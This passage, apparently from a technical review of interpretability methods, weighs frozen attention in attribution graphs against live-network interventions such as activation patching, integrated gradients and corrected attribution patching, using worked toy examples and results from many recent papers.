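To test this, Kamath and colleagues added a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the query-side input to these heads, without changing "yellow" in the prompt. Attention to "banana" fell in the concordance heads and rose in the discordance heads, and the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Scaling the output of even one such head could change the answer. Turning "No" into "Yes" through the concordance heads took stronger steering than turning "Yes" into "No" through the discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that the model may accept a statement only if several checks succeed, but reject it if any one fails.

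The same heads appear to check arithmetic. Haiku accepts 18 + 5 = 23 and rejects 18 + 6 = 23. In both cases, the "23" token has features for numbers spaced five apart. These features raise the concordance heads' scores when paired with a 5 and lower them when paired with a 6.

### From scores to attention weights

QK attributions, like the feature pairs of Ge and colleagues, explain scores and not attention weights. Suppose a bias on the query side adds 2 to both scores in the two-position head. The first position's score rises from about 1.1 to 3.1, and the bias now supplies most of it. Its attention weight stays at 0.75 because the second position's score rises by the same amount. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Their method can show what lowered attention to the competing positions, but a researcher has to look for it by hand.

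Attention-causal communication (ACC), which Franco and Crovella introduced in 2025, starts instead from the head's attention to a particular position. It looks for a small set of contributions from earlier components whose removal would stop the head from attending there. ACC used a linear stand-in for the softmax, which brought spurious components into its graphs. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) introduced ACC++, which uses the real attention weight instead.

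ACC++ uses singular value decomposition to split a head's QK matrix into pairs of directions, one for queries and one for keys. Each earlier component's output along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their effect on the attention weight, estimated with integrated gradients, and removes them one at a time until the weight falls below a threshold. In the two-position head with a threshold of 0.6, it would select the key feature, because removing it lowers the weight to 0.5.

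On the indirect-object task, this change and a more precise definition of signals reduced the average graph from 639 edges to 154 in GPT-2 small, and from 7,086 to 215 in Gemma 2 2B. The graphs show that one head can attend to the right name for different reasons. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and a Name Mover head uses that mark to find it. When the correct name comes first in the pair, the same head relies on more general cues about sentence structure. If attention were frozen, the explanation would show a Name Mover copying a name in both cases.

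Franco and colleagues used a language model to describe each signal and judge the descriptions. By their statistical test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small but only 31% in Gemma 2 2B. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused an MLP to write a signal, so its graphs are incomplete at the MLPs, the part of the model that transcoder graphs were built to explain.

### Passing credit to queries and keys

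Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, keep the attention weights fixed but still give credit to the features that set them. Their method, Unpack, works backward from a logit. When credit reaches a position that a head attended to, Unpack gives a third each to the components that supplied the copied value, those that supplied the key, and those that supplied the query.

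In the two-position head, the first position gets credit of 1.5, so the key feature gets 0.5. That is better than the 0 it gets from a frozen graph, but removing the feature lowers the output by only 0.25. If the second position supplies 4 instead of 1, the key feature still gets 0.5, but removing it now raises the output from 2.5 to 3, because it had been drawing attention away from the larger value. Chen and colleagues state that their scores measure contribution to the computation that took place, which can differ from causal effect.

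Freezing attention cuts off the route from the S-Inhibition Heads to the Name Movers' queries in the indirect-object circuit, but Unpack recovers it. When Chen and colleagues started from the Name Movers and followed the query branch, the S-Inhibition Heads appeared every time, and their median rank among earlier heads was first. On the key branch, their median rank was tenth.

Chen and colleagues also gave each component an influence score, based on how much its contribution to later attention scores varies across positions. The measure ignores contributions that are equal at every position, because the softmax cancels them. They then removed each component's output from the input to later attention layers and recorded the increase in prediction error. Within each layer, the rank correlation between influence score and increase in error was between 0.72 and 0.86 in models with 160 million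 to 6.9 billion parameters. But a high influence score alone doesn't show that a component matters for a particular task. First-layer components scored high on both indirect-object prompts and control prompts in which no name repeats.

### Changing the attention layers

Another approach is to replace attention layers with something easier to interpret, as transcoders do for MLPs. Jermyn and colleagues trained a wide attention layer with many simple heads to imitate an original one. Some of its heads were interpretable, including a few that seemed to perform induction, but the researchers couldn't solve the training problems. They had more success with multitoken transcoders, whose features move between positions using combinations of the original heads' attention patterns. Because these features are built from the original patterns, they can't be used to explain those patterns.

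Their results also complicate explanations that treat each head separately. When they restricted each multitoken feature to a single head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They take this as evidence that models spread one attention behavior across several heads.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, built a replacement layer called Lorsa out of many small, sparsely active heads. In the 2025 version of the paper, they combined Lorsa with transcoders in a two-layer model and obtained a clear graph of induction, including the feature pairs behind the attention scores. The model was too weak to show much else. By April 2026, Lin, Chanin and Hanna had announced public software that builds such graphs for a larger model, Qwen3-1.7B, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit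 Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (2026). Each attention unit is a node, and selecting it shows the query and key features that contributed most to its attention.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) changed the model itself by adding an on-off switch to every connection between two positions. They trained the model to use as few connections as possible while keeping its prediction loss near a target. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo 7B kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

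Sparse attention makes it much easier to find the heads behind an edge. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse GPT-2 carry 80% of the influence of the "large" features on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Draye and colleagues could then trace those heads' keys mainly to features for "opposite" and "large". They still froze the nonlinear parts to compute the edges. Their explanations also describe the retrained model, and the original may solve the same task differently.

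### Have the two halves been put back together?

Defenders of freezing can reply that explaining attention was always the second step. When Ameisen and colleagues introduced their graphs, they pointed to the study of QK circuits as the way to do this. Several of them co-wrote the paper by Kamath and colleagues, which appeared four months later. Explaining attention also depends on freezing it first, since head loadings use frozen attention weights to find the heads worth explaining.

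The reply is a fair defense of the research program, but it doesn't justify a graph for which nobody has taken the second step, and nobody has for most published graphs. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, a 2025 review by several laboratories, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues noted that no one had yet reproduced the attention extension on open models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) still freezes attention and states that its direct effects leave out how features change attention patterns.

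Researchers who have taken both steps have connected them only loosely. A researcher can now follow an edge to the heads that carried it, and then to the feature pairs behind those heads' scores, which is enough to suggest an experiment like the one on "Aunt Sally". But edges are measured in output and feature pairs in attention score, and converting between the two requires the softmax and the values at every competing position. In the two-position head, for example, the key feature always adds about 1.1 to the first position's score, but removing it can either lower or raise the output.

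## The case for relying on interventions in the live network

Two attention heads can have the same frozen explanation and still respond differently to the same change. One is the two-position head, which gives its first position an attention score of x·ln 3. The other copies the same values, but its score for the first position is ln 3 whatever x is. At x = 1 the scores are equal. Both heads then give the first position a weight of 0.75 and output 1.75, and freezing the weight yields one equation for both:

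y = 1.5x + 0.25

At x = −1, the fixed-score head outputs −1.25, as the equation predicts. The original head lowers its weight to 0.25 and outputs 0.25.

This small example is a proof because anyone who has only the frozen explanation must make the same prediction for both heads, and that prediction will be wrong for at least one. A better dictionary or a more exact calculation wouldn't help, because the explanation leaves out how the score depends on x.

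The plain gradient at x = 1 distinguishes these two heads, because it is 1.5 for one and about 1.71 for the other. But it can also miss a difference between heads. An attention score is the product of a query and a key, so it can contain x² if both depend on x. A third head with the score (x² − x + 1)·ln 3 has the same output and slope as the original head at x = 1, but it outputs about −1.89 at x = −1.

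The fourth view of freezing starts from this problem. It holds that a claim about what would have happened must be supported by a rerun of the live network with the change made, or by an estimate built for that particular rerun. A frozen explanation can still describe the original run.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a more general result about scores for a model's inputs. They imagine a person who sees the scores and wants to know how the output would respond if one input moved a little, such as whether a higher credit score would improve an applicant's chance of a loan. The theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A complete method's scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a chosen baseline:

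Σ_j score_j = f(x) − average of f over the baseline

A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of single-input functions, it gives each input the same score it would give if that input's function were the whole model. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's contribution over many subsets of the other inputs.

The theorem also assumes that the input is free to vary around its current value, x, and that the baseline puts some weight outside the neighborhood the person is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behavior near x with piecewise linear behavior elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this last condition if the behavior near x is itself piecewise linear.

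Under these assumptions, any score is compatible with any behavior near x. For example, two models might each have one input, with a baseline of 0 and a current value of 1. The first model outputs x everywhere. The second model's output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1.2 at x = 0.8, then falls along the line 2 − x, passing through 1 at x = 1. Completeness alone fixes the score at f(1) − f(0) = 1 for both, but raising x slightly above 1 increases the first model's output and lowers the second's.

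A test based only on the scores is therefore not guaranteed to beat random guessing. If it flags every rising model at least 80% of the time, it also flags some falling models at least 80% of the time. This is a worst-case result, so such a test might still do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues checked on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images.

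They make exceptions for linear models, where most methods are right, and for infinitesimal changes, where the plain gradient is right. Otherwise they recommend querying the model directly. In their example, about 20,000 evaluations are enough to detect a model's sensitivity to ten pixels of a watermark more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. That figure assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change.

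The person in the theorem knows only the scores and the broad class to which the model belongs. An interpretability researcher also has the weights, which identify the model, and can tell the two heads above apart by reading the QK circuit. The theorem also does not apply directly to frozen explanations, because it concerns scores that depend only on the function a model computes, whereas frozen scores can differ between two networks that compute the same function. But frozen scores are still limited as evidence. A researcher who correctly predicts the effect of an intervention from a frozen graph has relied on something besides the graph's numbers, such as the weights or an assumption that attention would barely change.

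### Activation patching and its cheap estimate

Activation patching, the standard against which Jafari and colleagues judged RelP, tests a counterfactual by carrying it out. For a component n, prompts x and x′ that differ in one detail, and an output measure L, with everything after n free to respond,

effect(n) = L(x with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

Nanda illustrates this with two prompts, one in which John gives Mary a bag and one in which Mary gives John a bag. Patching GPT-2 small's residual stream at one layer and position at a time shows that the information determining the answer is at the repeated name in early layers and moves to the final position around layers 7 and 8.

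The direction of a patch determines whether it tests sufficiency or necessity. Inserting an activation from a prompt that produces the behavior into a run on a prompt that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behavior. The reverse patch tests whether it is necessary. If either of two components could produce the behavior alone, patching them individually will show that both are sufficient but neither is necessary.

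Each patch takes a forward pass. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Attribution patching avoids a separate forward pass for each activation by multiplying the change in that activation by the ordinary gradient.

The method freezes no component, but it holds the slope constant over the whole change. This works well when the change is small relative to the network's curvature. Nanda found that its estimates agreed well with activation patching for the outputs of individual heads in GPT-2 small, but poorly for the residual stream and the first MLP. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports no significant correlation between the estimates and the real effects (r = 0.09) in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and instructions.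 One type of perturbation had a negative real effect but the largest positive estimate of any type.

### Correcting the estimate

RelP tries to improve attribution patching by freezing more of the network. Other corrections go the opposite way and let the estimate follow the live network through some or all of the change. In the two-position head, lowering x from 1 to −1 gives these results:

| Method | Change in output |
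|---|---|
| Frozen attention | −3.00 |
| Gradient at x = 1 | −3.41 |
| Gradient at x = 1, with a second-order term | −1.99 |
| Gradient at the midpoint, x = 0 | −1.45 |
| Average of the gradients at x = 0.5 and x = −0.5 | −1.49 |
| Rerun | −1.50 |

For the fixed-score head, every method in the table gives the correct value, −3. Averaging gradients along the path therefore works for both heads, while freezing attention works only for this one.

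Integrated gradients is the general form of this averaging. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016), in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, developed it after finding that gradients often highlighted the wrong parts of an image. For a photograph that a network classified as a reflex camera, most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas slightly raised the score for "reflex camera". The output had saturated. As the researchers brightened images from black, the scores for most of them leveled off at about a fifth of full intensity, so the gradient at the finished image missed the pixels that had raised the score. Their method averages over the whole path from a baseline b to the input x:

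score_i = (x_i − b_i) × average of ∂F/∂x_i along the path

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores sum to F(x) − F(b).

Integrated gradients is still worth recommending here, even though the impossibility theorem covers it, because the theorem is about predicting changes near x from a path that runs to a distant baseline. If the path runs from a component's original activation to its patched one, and nothing else is patched, the sum rule makes the score equal to the effect of that patch. When several components move along the path together, a component's score may not equal its separate effect. For the product of 3 and 2 discussed earlier, integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives the same scores as the half rule, so it understates the effect of removing either factor alone. Getting each separate effect right requires a separate path for each component, which gives up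 much of the saving in compute.

Kramár and colleagues make a narrower correction, aimed at the softmax. Suppose a position's score exceeds that of its only competitor by 7, so its attention weight is 0.999. If a patch lowers the score by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will fall by less than 0.01, but it actually falls by 0.95. Their method, AtP\*, recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network:

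estimate = (new weights − old weights) · ∂L/∂weights

Recomputing the softmax for all queries and keys together takes less compute than two extra forward passes. It also measures the effect through the attention weights, which frozen attention omits. For the separate key feature in the earlier version of the two-position head, recomputing the softmax gives the true effect of 0.25, while the plain gradient gives 0.21 and frozen attention gives 0.

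AtP\* also addresses cancellation between direct and indirect effects. If a component's direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect is −4.5, a 10% error in the indirect effect can shrink the estimated total from 0.5 to 0.05. AtP\* therefore blocks the gradient through one layer at a time and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer's gradient is equivalent to clamping its output, so this correction also uses some freezing.

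Most of the remaining error seems to come from the rest of the network. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared the curvature of a patched component's own activation function with the curvature of the model's output with respect to that component. The output's curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They correct the estimate with a second-order term for the whole network, computed once or in several steps along the path. The table shows the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

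| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect object | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, indirect object | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too costly |
| Pythia 410M, indirect object | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, factual recall | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |

The corrections work very well in the first two rows. But on factual recall, even the best estimate is off by about 40%, and in Pythia a single second-order step makes the error much larger. A researcher who needs the size of an effect in cases like these still has to run the patch.

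### Matching the estimate to the intervention

An estimate also has to be for the right change to a connection. Suppose one connection carries a signal of 5 on this input and 4.8 on average, while another carries 1 on this input and −1 on average. If the output changes one-for-one with each signal, setting the connections to zero has effects of 5 and 1. Replacing each signal with its average has effects of 0.2 and 2, so the second connection now has the larger effect.

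*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured how much this matters in a network that models the fruit fly's visual system. The network has 604 classes of connection between cell types, few enough to intervene on every one. In ten trained versions of the network and for two behaviors, Dhawan replaced each connection's signal with zero, with its average over other movies, or with its signal during the other behavior. Dhawan used the measured effects as the ground truth for attribution patching applied to connections.

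Scores designed for replacement with zero predicted its effects well, with rank correlations of about 0.89, but the same scores had a correlation of only 0.126 with the effects of replacement with the average. Dhawan then added a term for the signal that the average puts back, and the correlation rose to 0.872. The new score still used a single gradient, so most of the original failure came from estimating the effect of the wrong change.

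The mismatch did much less harm to the search for important connections. With matching, the probability that a connection from the true top 20 outranked one from outside it rose only from 0.933 to 0.970. A mismatched score may therefore be good enough for making a shortlist, but not for reporting effect sizes. Matching also helped integrated gradients less, with correlations of 0.565 and 0.385 for the two behaviors, perhaps because Dhawan moved all 604 connections along one path and then compared the scores with separate interventions. These results come from a fly-vision model, and the same numbers may not hold for language models.

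The share of an effect that frozen attention omits can also depend on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compares swapping a model's whole state at one place with swapping only a learned part of it. Freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of the whole swap. For the learned swaps, the part of the effect outside the intended route came largely through the attention weights at the position where the model produces its answer. A position with an attention weight of 0.01 receives substantial attention once its score rises by about 4.6, and a learned direction can produce such a rise where an ordinary swap doesn't. Testing frozen attention on one kind of patch is therefore weak evidence about how well it works for another.

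*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) builds an attribution graph around a particular intervention. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the residual stream of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Some features, which they call gates, promote the answer "No". A typical gate is most active without an injection and weakens as the vector grows in either direction, so its slope at any one strength is a poor guide to its overall response. The researchers therefore integrate over the strength s, from zero to the value they used:

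importance of feature A = (1/ΔL) ∫ (∂L/∂A)(∂A/∂s) ds

Here ΔL is the total change in the output measure. With K points along the path, the calculation takes about as much compute as 4K forward passes, regardless of the number of features. A gate in layer 45 is prominent in the resulting graph for "bread", and the researchers had already ranked it first by its direct contribution to "No".

Interventions support the gates' role in detection. Setting the top gates to the activations they have without an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. The same test on the 200 features with the largest direct contributions to "Yes" made no meaningful difference, although their scores had made them look just as relevant. One possible reason is that a direct contribution compares a feature with zero, while the test returned it to its normal value.

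### What reruns cost and what they leave out

Defenders of freezing can object that running one pass per component takes too much compute for a first search. Kramár and colleagues address this by ranking components by estimated effect and running real patches on the highest-ranked ones, which exposes false positives. To look for components the ranking missed, they patch random groups of the rest and calculate an upper limit on any remaining effect.

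A few real patches can also improve the estimates for unpatched components. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, ran 256 patches per MLP layer in Gemma 2 9B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons. They used some on a representative sample, shifted the other estimates by the sample's median error, and used the remaining patches on the neurons with the largest estimated effects. At equal running time, this left 17% to 26% less error than using every patch on the largest estimates. The method also helped in a model with 32 billion parameters. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) applies a simpler correction in a small model, multiplying every estimate by one factor fitted to a few real interventions. These methods make it practical to estimate live effects, though they usually still take more compute than a single backward pass.

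A more serious objection is that a rerun measures an effect without describing the mechanism. Rerunning the two heads at x = −1 gives −1.25 and 0.25, but these numbers don't explain why the heads differ. Nanda makes the same point about the bag example. The patches show where the information about the repeated name travels, but they fit different accounts of what the model computes from it. Because both prompts call for a name, the patches also can't show how the model computes that a name should come next.

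Individual effects also don't explain how components work together. Dhawan ranked the fly network's connections by their true individual effects, kept the highest and set the rest to zero. A median of 320 of the 604 connections had to be kept for the network to reproduce its behavior on most test clips. Individual effects can also be misleadingly small when components back one another up or compensate for damage. A frozen graph at least provides a hypothesis about how the parts combine, which a researcher can test by rerunning the network.

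Interventions can also push a network into states it never reaches on its own. If two features always rise and fall together, patching one without the other creates a combination that the later layers have never processed. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found departures from the network's natural states across a wide range of methods, and notes that some experiments multiply features by up to 15. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes earlier work in which a patch succeeded by activating a normally dormant pathway, though researchers dispute how common this is. When this happens, the measured effect is real, but it is weak evidence of how the model normally produces its answer.

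The same objection applies to clamping. At x = −1, the frozen two-position head combines a negative input with an attention weight of 0.75, which the live head never does. Changing only the prompt and running the whole model avoids artificial states, but it changes many activations at once, so the result no longer isolates any one component.

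## Do frozen graphs predict what interventions do?

To check an attribution graph, a researcher changes a feature, predicts the effects from the edges, and runs the original model to see whether they occur. In the most detailed measurements of this kind, Ameisen and colleagues found that the edges rank nearby effects fairly well but are much less reliable for effects many layers later. They held attention patterns fixed in the original model during these tests, so their results don't include the error that critics of frozen attention worry about most.

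### Three ways to patch a feature

A cross-layer feature is awkward to change because it writes to many layers at once. Suppose a feature writes to the MLP outputs of layers 2 and 3, and in the original model layer 3's output partly depends on layer 2's. If a researcher adds the feature's vector at both layers during a run, layer 3 receives the added vector and also responds to the change in layer 2, so the effect is counted twice.

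Constrained patching avoids this. The researcher chooses a range of layers, calculates what each MLP output in that range would be with the feature at its new value, and clamps the outputs to those values. Only MLPs after the range can respond to the change. Attention patterns in all layers keep their values from the unmodified run.

Iterative patching lets features inside the range respond to the intervention, but the dictionary, not the original MLPs, computes those responses. The researcher recomputes the features layer by layer and puts the resulting residual stream back into the model at the end of the range. Ameisen and colleagues warn that errors can build up as the dictionary repeatedly encodes and decodes activations. They prefer constrained patching for checking edges, while Hanna and colleagues made iterative patching the default in circuit-tracer.

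Their software also offers direct-effects patching, which measures the same quantity as an edge. This method clamps attention patterns, normalization denominators and MLP outputs, so a change can reach its target only along linear paths.

For example, suppose feature A is in layer 1, B in layer 3 and C in layer 5. A contributes 2 to B's pre-activation and 1 directly to C's. B has an activation of 3 and contributes 3 to C. Setting A to zero should lower B from 3 to 1 and B's contribution to C by 2.

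| Test | MLPs that can't respond | Expected fall in C |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained patching, layers 1 to 2 | layers 1 and 2 | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Constrained patching, layers 1 to 4 | layers 1 to 4 | 1 |
| Iterative patching, layers 1 to 4 | none, but features replace the MLPs | 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Direct-effects patching | all | 1 |

Only the test in the first row lets the original MLP in layer 3 respond to the loss of A. If that MLP doesn't behave as feature B implies, C will fall by some amount other than 3.

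### Edges that must pass the test

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that, with attention frozen, an intervention is "nearly forced" to confirm a direct edge from A to B. Removing A changes the residual stream by a known vector, and B's pre-activation is the dot product of that stream with B's encoder. B must fall by about the amount on the edge, even if the original MLPs work nothing like the dictionary. This result is guaranteed if the patched range extends to the layer where B reads. The real test is of indirect effects, such as whether removing A lowers C through B.

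This affects how much the case studies prove. In the acronym graph, suppressing the features for "Digital" was almost certain to weaken the "say D_" features. A fall in the later "say DAG" features, or in the logit, is better evidence that the graph predicts what interventions do.

When Ameisen and colleagues tested 36 + 59, they suppressed the features for a number ending in 6. This weakened the features for the last digit of the sum but left those for its approximate size mostly unaffected. Claude 3.5 Haiku then confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit was still 9, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, which is consistent with separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size. But suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, where the same reasoning would give 92, and the researchers caution against reading much into the exact digits.

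The choice of layers also made confirmation more likely. In the acronym tests, the researchers tried different end layers for the patched range and used the one that suppressed the logit most. They usually patched whole groups of features and checked only the direction of the effect. They describe this validation as very coarse, since a graph makes much finer predictions about individual features and layers.

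### How well influence predicts ablation

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and compared the results with each feature's influence, the score they use to prune graphs. To calculate influence, they take the absolute sizes of the edges, scale those entering each node to sum to 1, multiply them along each path, and add up the products.

A feature's influence on the logits predicted how far ablating the feature would shift the model's output distribution. Influence was a better predictor than the feature's direct edge to the logits, which was better than the feature's activation. This supports tracing paths through the graph instead of looking only at direct contributions.

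They also measured the influence of one feature on another. They ablated the source feature by constrained patching, over the range from its own layer to two layers later, and recorded the effect as the relative change in the target's activation. The Spearman correlation between influence and effect was 0.72. Few pairs combined a large influence with no effect, or a small influence with a large effect.

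A Spearman correlation compares rankings, so 0.72 doesn't show that the predicted effect sizes were right. It doesn't test signs either, because influence scores are unsigned and the researchers took the absolute value of each effect. Including direct edges that were nearly certain to pass alongside indirect effects probably raises the correlation. The short patching range may lower it, because patching left a cross-layer feature's writes to later layers unchanged, while the graph's influence score included them.

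### Direction and size of a perturbation's effect

Ameisen and colleagues tested whether the local replacement model as a whole responds like the original, which correlations between pairs of features don't show. They made the same perturbation in both models and compared the changes in activations at each later layer. They perturbed one token position at a time, by adding a feature's encoder vector, adding a random vector or changing an earlier feature. They consider the last closest to what the model normally encounters.

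One layer after the perturbation, the two sets of changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The cosine measures whether two vectors point the same way, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. If c is the cosine and r is the length of the replacement model's change divided by that of the original's, the error relative to the original change is

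error = 1 + r² − 2rc

With c = 0.8, the error is 0.4 when the two changes are equally long, and no value of r brings it below 0.36. Nearly all the error one layer out therefore comes from the difference in direction.

The errors compound further downstream. The predicted and actual changes gradually diverge in direction, but their sizes can become very different. With the largest dictionaries, the predicted directions were slightly less accurate and the predicted sizes were worse. Ordinary per-layer transcoders had about the same cosine similarity. Their squared error was lower after one layer, but in the largest versions it grew slightly faster after several layers.

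Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalization causes the errors in size. If a perturbation turns the vector (7, 1) into (14, 1), the normalized first entry rises only from 1.40 to 1.41 with a live denominator, but doubles to 2.80 with a frozen one. A live network repeatedly shrinks such perturbations, while the local replacement model passes them on at full size. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by also freezing the original model's denominators.

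Based on these results, a graph can suggest which features a change will affect over the next few layers, but it is a poor guide to how large the effect will be at the end of a long chain.

### Frozen attention in both models

Ameisen and colleagues mention in an aside that the original model in this comparison also had frozen attention patterns. They clamped attention in their other perturbation experiments too. This was a sensible way to check whether the dictionary's features interact as the graph implies, because it removed one source of disagreement. But as a result, none of the figures above includes the error from freezing attention.

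In the two-position head, the frozen prediction would pass such a test perfectly, even for the change from x = 1 to x = −1, where it is twice the live effect.

### Steering below zero

An edge compares a feature's activation with zero, so the natural test is to set the feature to zero. This often has too little effect to change a model's answer, so Ameisen and colleagues set features to negative multiples of their original values. In the acronym example, a factor of −1 on the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the logit, while −5 had a visible one. When they added features that weren't active on a prompt, they often set them much higher than usual.

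Multiplying an activation by M changes its direct contribution by (M − 1) times the edge. A factor of −1 therefore has twice the direct effect of removing the feature (M = 0), and a factor of −5 has six times the direct effect of removing it. If a model changes its answer only at a factor of −5, the experiment supports the direction of the edge but not its size.

Hanna and colleagues used factors of this size on Gemma 2 2B. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they multiplied the "Texas" features by −4 and set "California" features to 10 times their original value. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. This is good evidence that the features can control which state's capital the model names, but weaker evidence about how much the "Texas" features contributed to "Austin" in the original run.

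Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they have to overshoot because their interventions capture only part of each mechanism. They may well be right, since constrained patching leaves a feature's later writes unchanged, and other features or the error terms may carry the same information. But they would also have to overshoot if the graph exaggerated the feature's importance. Steering harder can't distinguish these explanations. It also pushes features to negative values that JumpReLU never produces, and it can switch other features on or off.

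### Edges in long conversations

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) later tested many more graphs in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*. They trained dictionaries on Qwen 2.5 7B activations averaged over each turn of a conversation, so a graph needs one node per feature per turn instead of one for every token where the feature is active. They used gradients to compute the edges between features in four layers.

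To check the edges, they added a vector of length 1 in the source feature's direction at every token of its turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation. They did this for the 40 strongest edges in each graph, using 300 conversations and three kinds of dictionary, for a total of 36,000 interventions. The effect had the same sign as the edge almost every time overall, and in at least 95% of cases in every graph. The sizes of edges and effects were substantially correlated, though less in longer conversations.

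Der and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to nonlinear effects, which accumulate over long sequences and which a gradient omits. Another possible cause is the design of the test. For a turn-averaged feature, the edge is its activation times an average slope over the tokens of the turn. The intervention adds the same vector whatever the activation, so its first-order effect is the sum of the slopes:

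effect ≈ edge × (number of tokens in the turn) / (activation)

If two edges have equal slopes but activations of 2 and 6, one has three times the weight of the other, yet the intervention has the same effect on both. Even a perfectly linear network would therefore not give a perfect correlation. Differences in turn length add more scatter, and longer conversations may contain more of these differences. Neither factor changes the signs for turn-averaged features, because activations and token counts are positive. The agreement on signs is therefore the clearer result.

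Der and colleagues don't say whether attention was free to respond in their test. If it was, the agreement on signs suggests that freezing attention rarely changes the sign of a strong edge. If it was fixed, the test has the same limitation as the earlier ones. Either way, adding a small vector tests the slope near the original run, and removing a feature can have quite different effects.

### When frozen attention changes the verdict

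*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice can matter. It asks whether GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, uses its chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes before answering, when it adds two three-digit numbers. The researchers prepared 256 chains of thought with identical wording but different numbers. One chain, for 111 + 435, contains "511 + 30 = 541". If the researchers change 511 to 611, a model that relies on the written number should continue with 641, while a model that gets the sum some other way may still write 541.

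They tested this step under three conditions.

| Attention patterns | Model follows the altered number |
|---|---|
| Live | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from unaltered chains | 73.3% |
| Frozen, from altered chains | 14.7% |

The step seems to matter little when attention is live, but a great deal when attention is frozen at its values from an ordinary run. Kang and colleagues conclude that the model detects the inconsistency and shifts its attention away from the altered number.

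The third condition supports their interpretation. If forcing the model to use recorded patterns were itself responsible for the high figure, patterns from altered chains should have raised it too. A further experiment also supports the interpretation. When the researchers swapped the number's internal representation at a single layer, the model mostly followed the change if the layer was between 5 and 19, but mostly kept its original answer if the layer was earlier. They suggest that the early layers check the text for errors, so a change made after them comes too late for the model to adjust.

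Freezing attention made the model more than three times as likely to follow the altered number at this step, though the effect was less pronounced at most other steps. The frozen patterns also came from 20 other addition problems, whereas an attribution graph uses patterns from its own prompt. Frozen attention is the better guide to whether the model uses the number when it hasn't been altered, while live attention shows what happens if someone changes it. Whether the shift in attention should count as part of the number's effect is a separate question, which belongs to the dispute about compensation.

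### From one prompt to a task

Even if a graph correctly predicts interventions on its own prompt, the same features may not matter on other prompts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks and five models, with 1,000 examples per task. Each example's circuit was the top 10% of units, selected using either RelP or a version of integrated gradients. They measured how much of a typical example's circuit consisted of units that recurred in at least half the examples.

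| Unit | Integrated gradients | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and whole MLPs | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but not task-specific. With integrated gradients, ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, and with RelP the difference was 5.4 points. For neurons, the differences were 29.4 and 26.8 points respectively, so the few neurons that recur matter for their own task, except in the indirect-object task, where ablating them didn't change accuracy. In Gemma 2 2B, sparse autoencoder features were only slightly more consistent than neurons.

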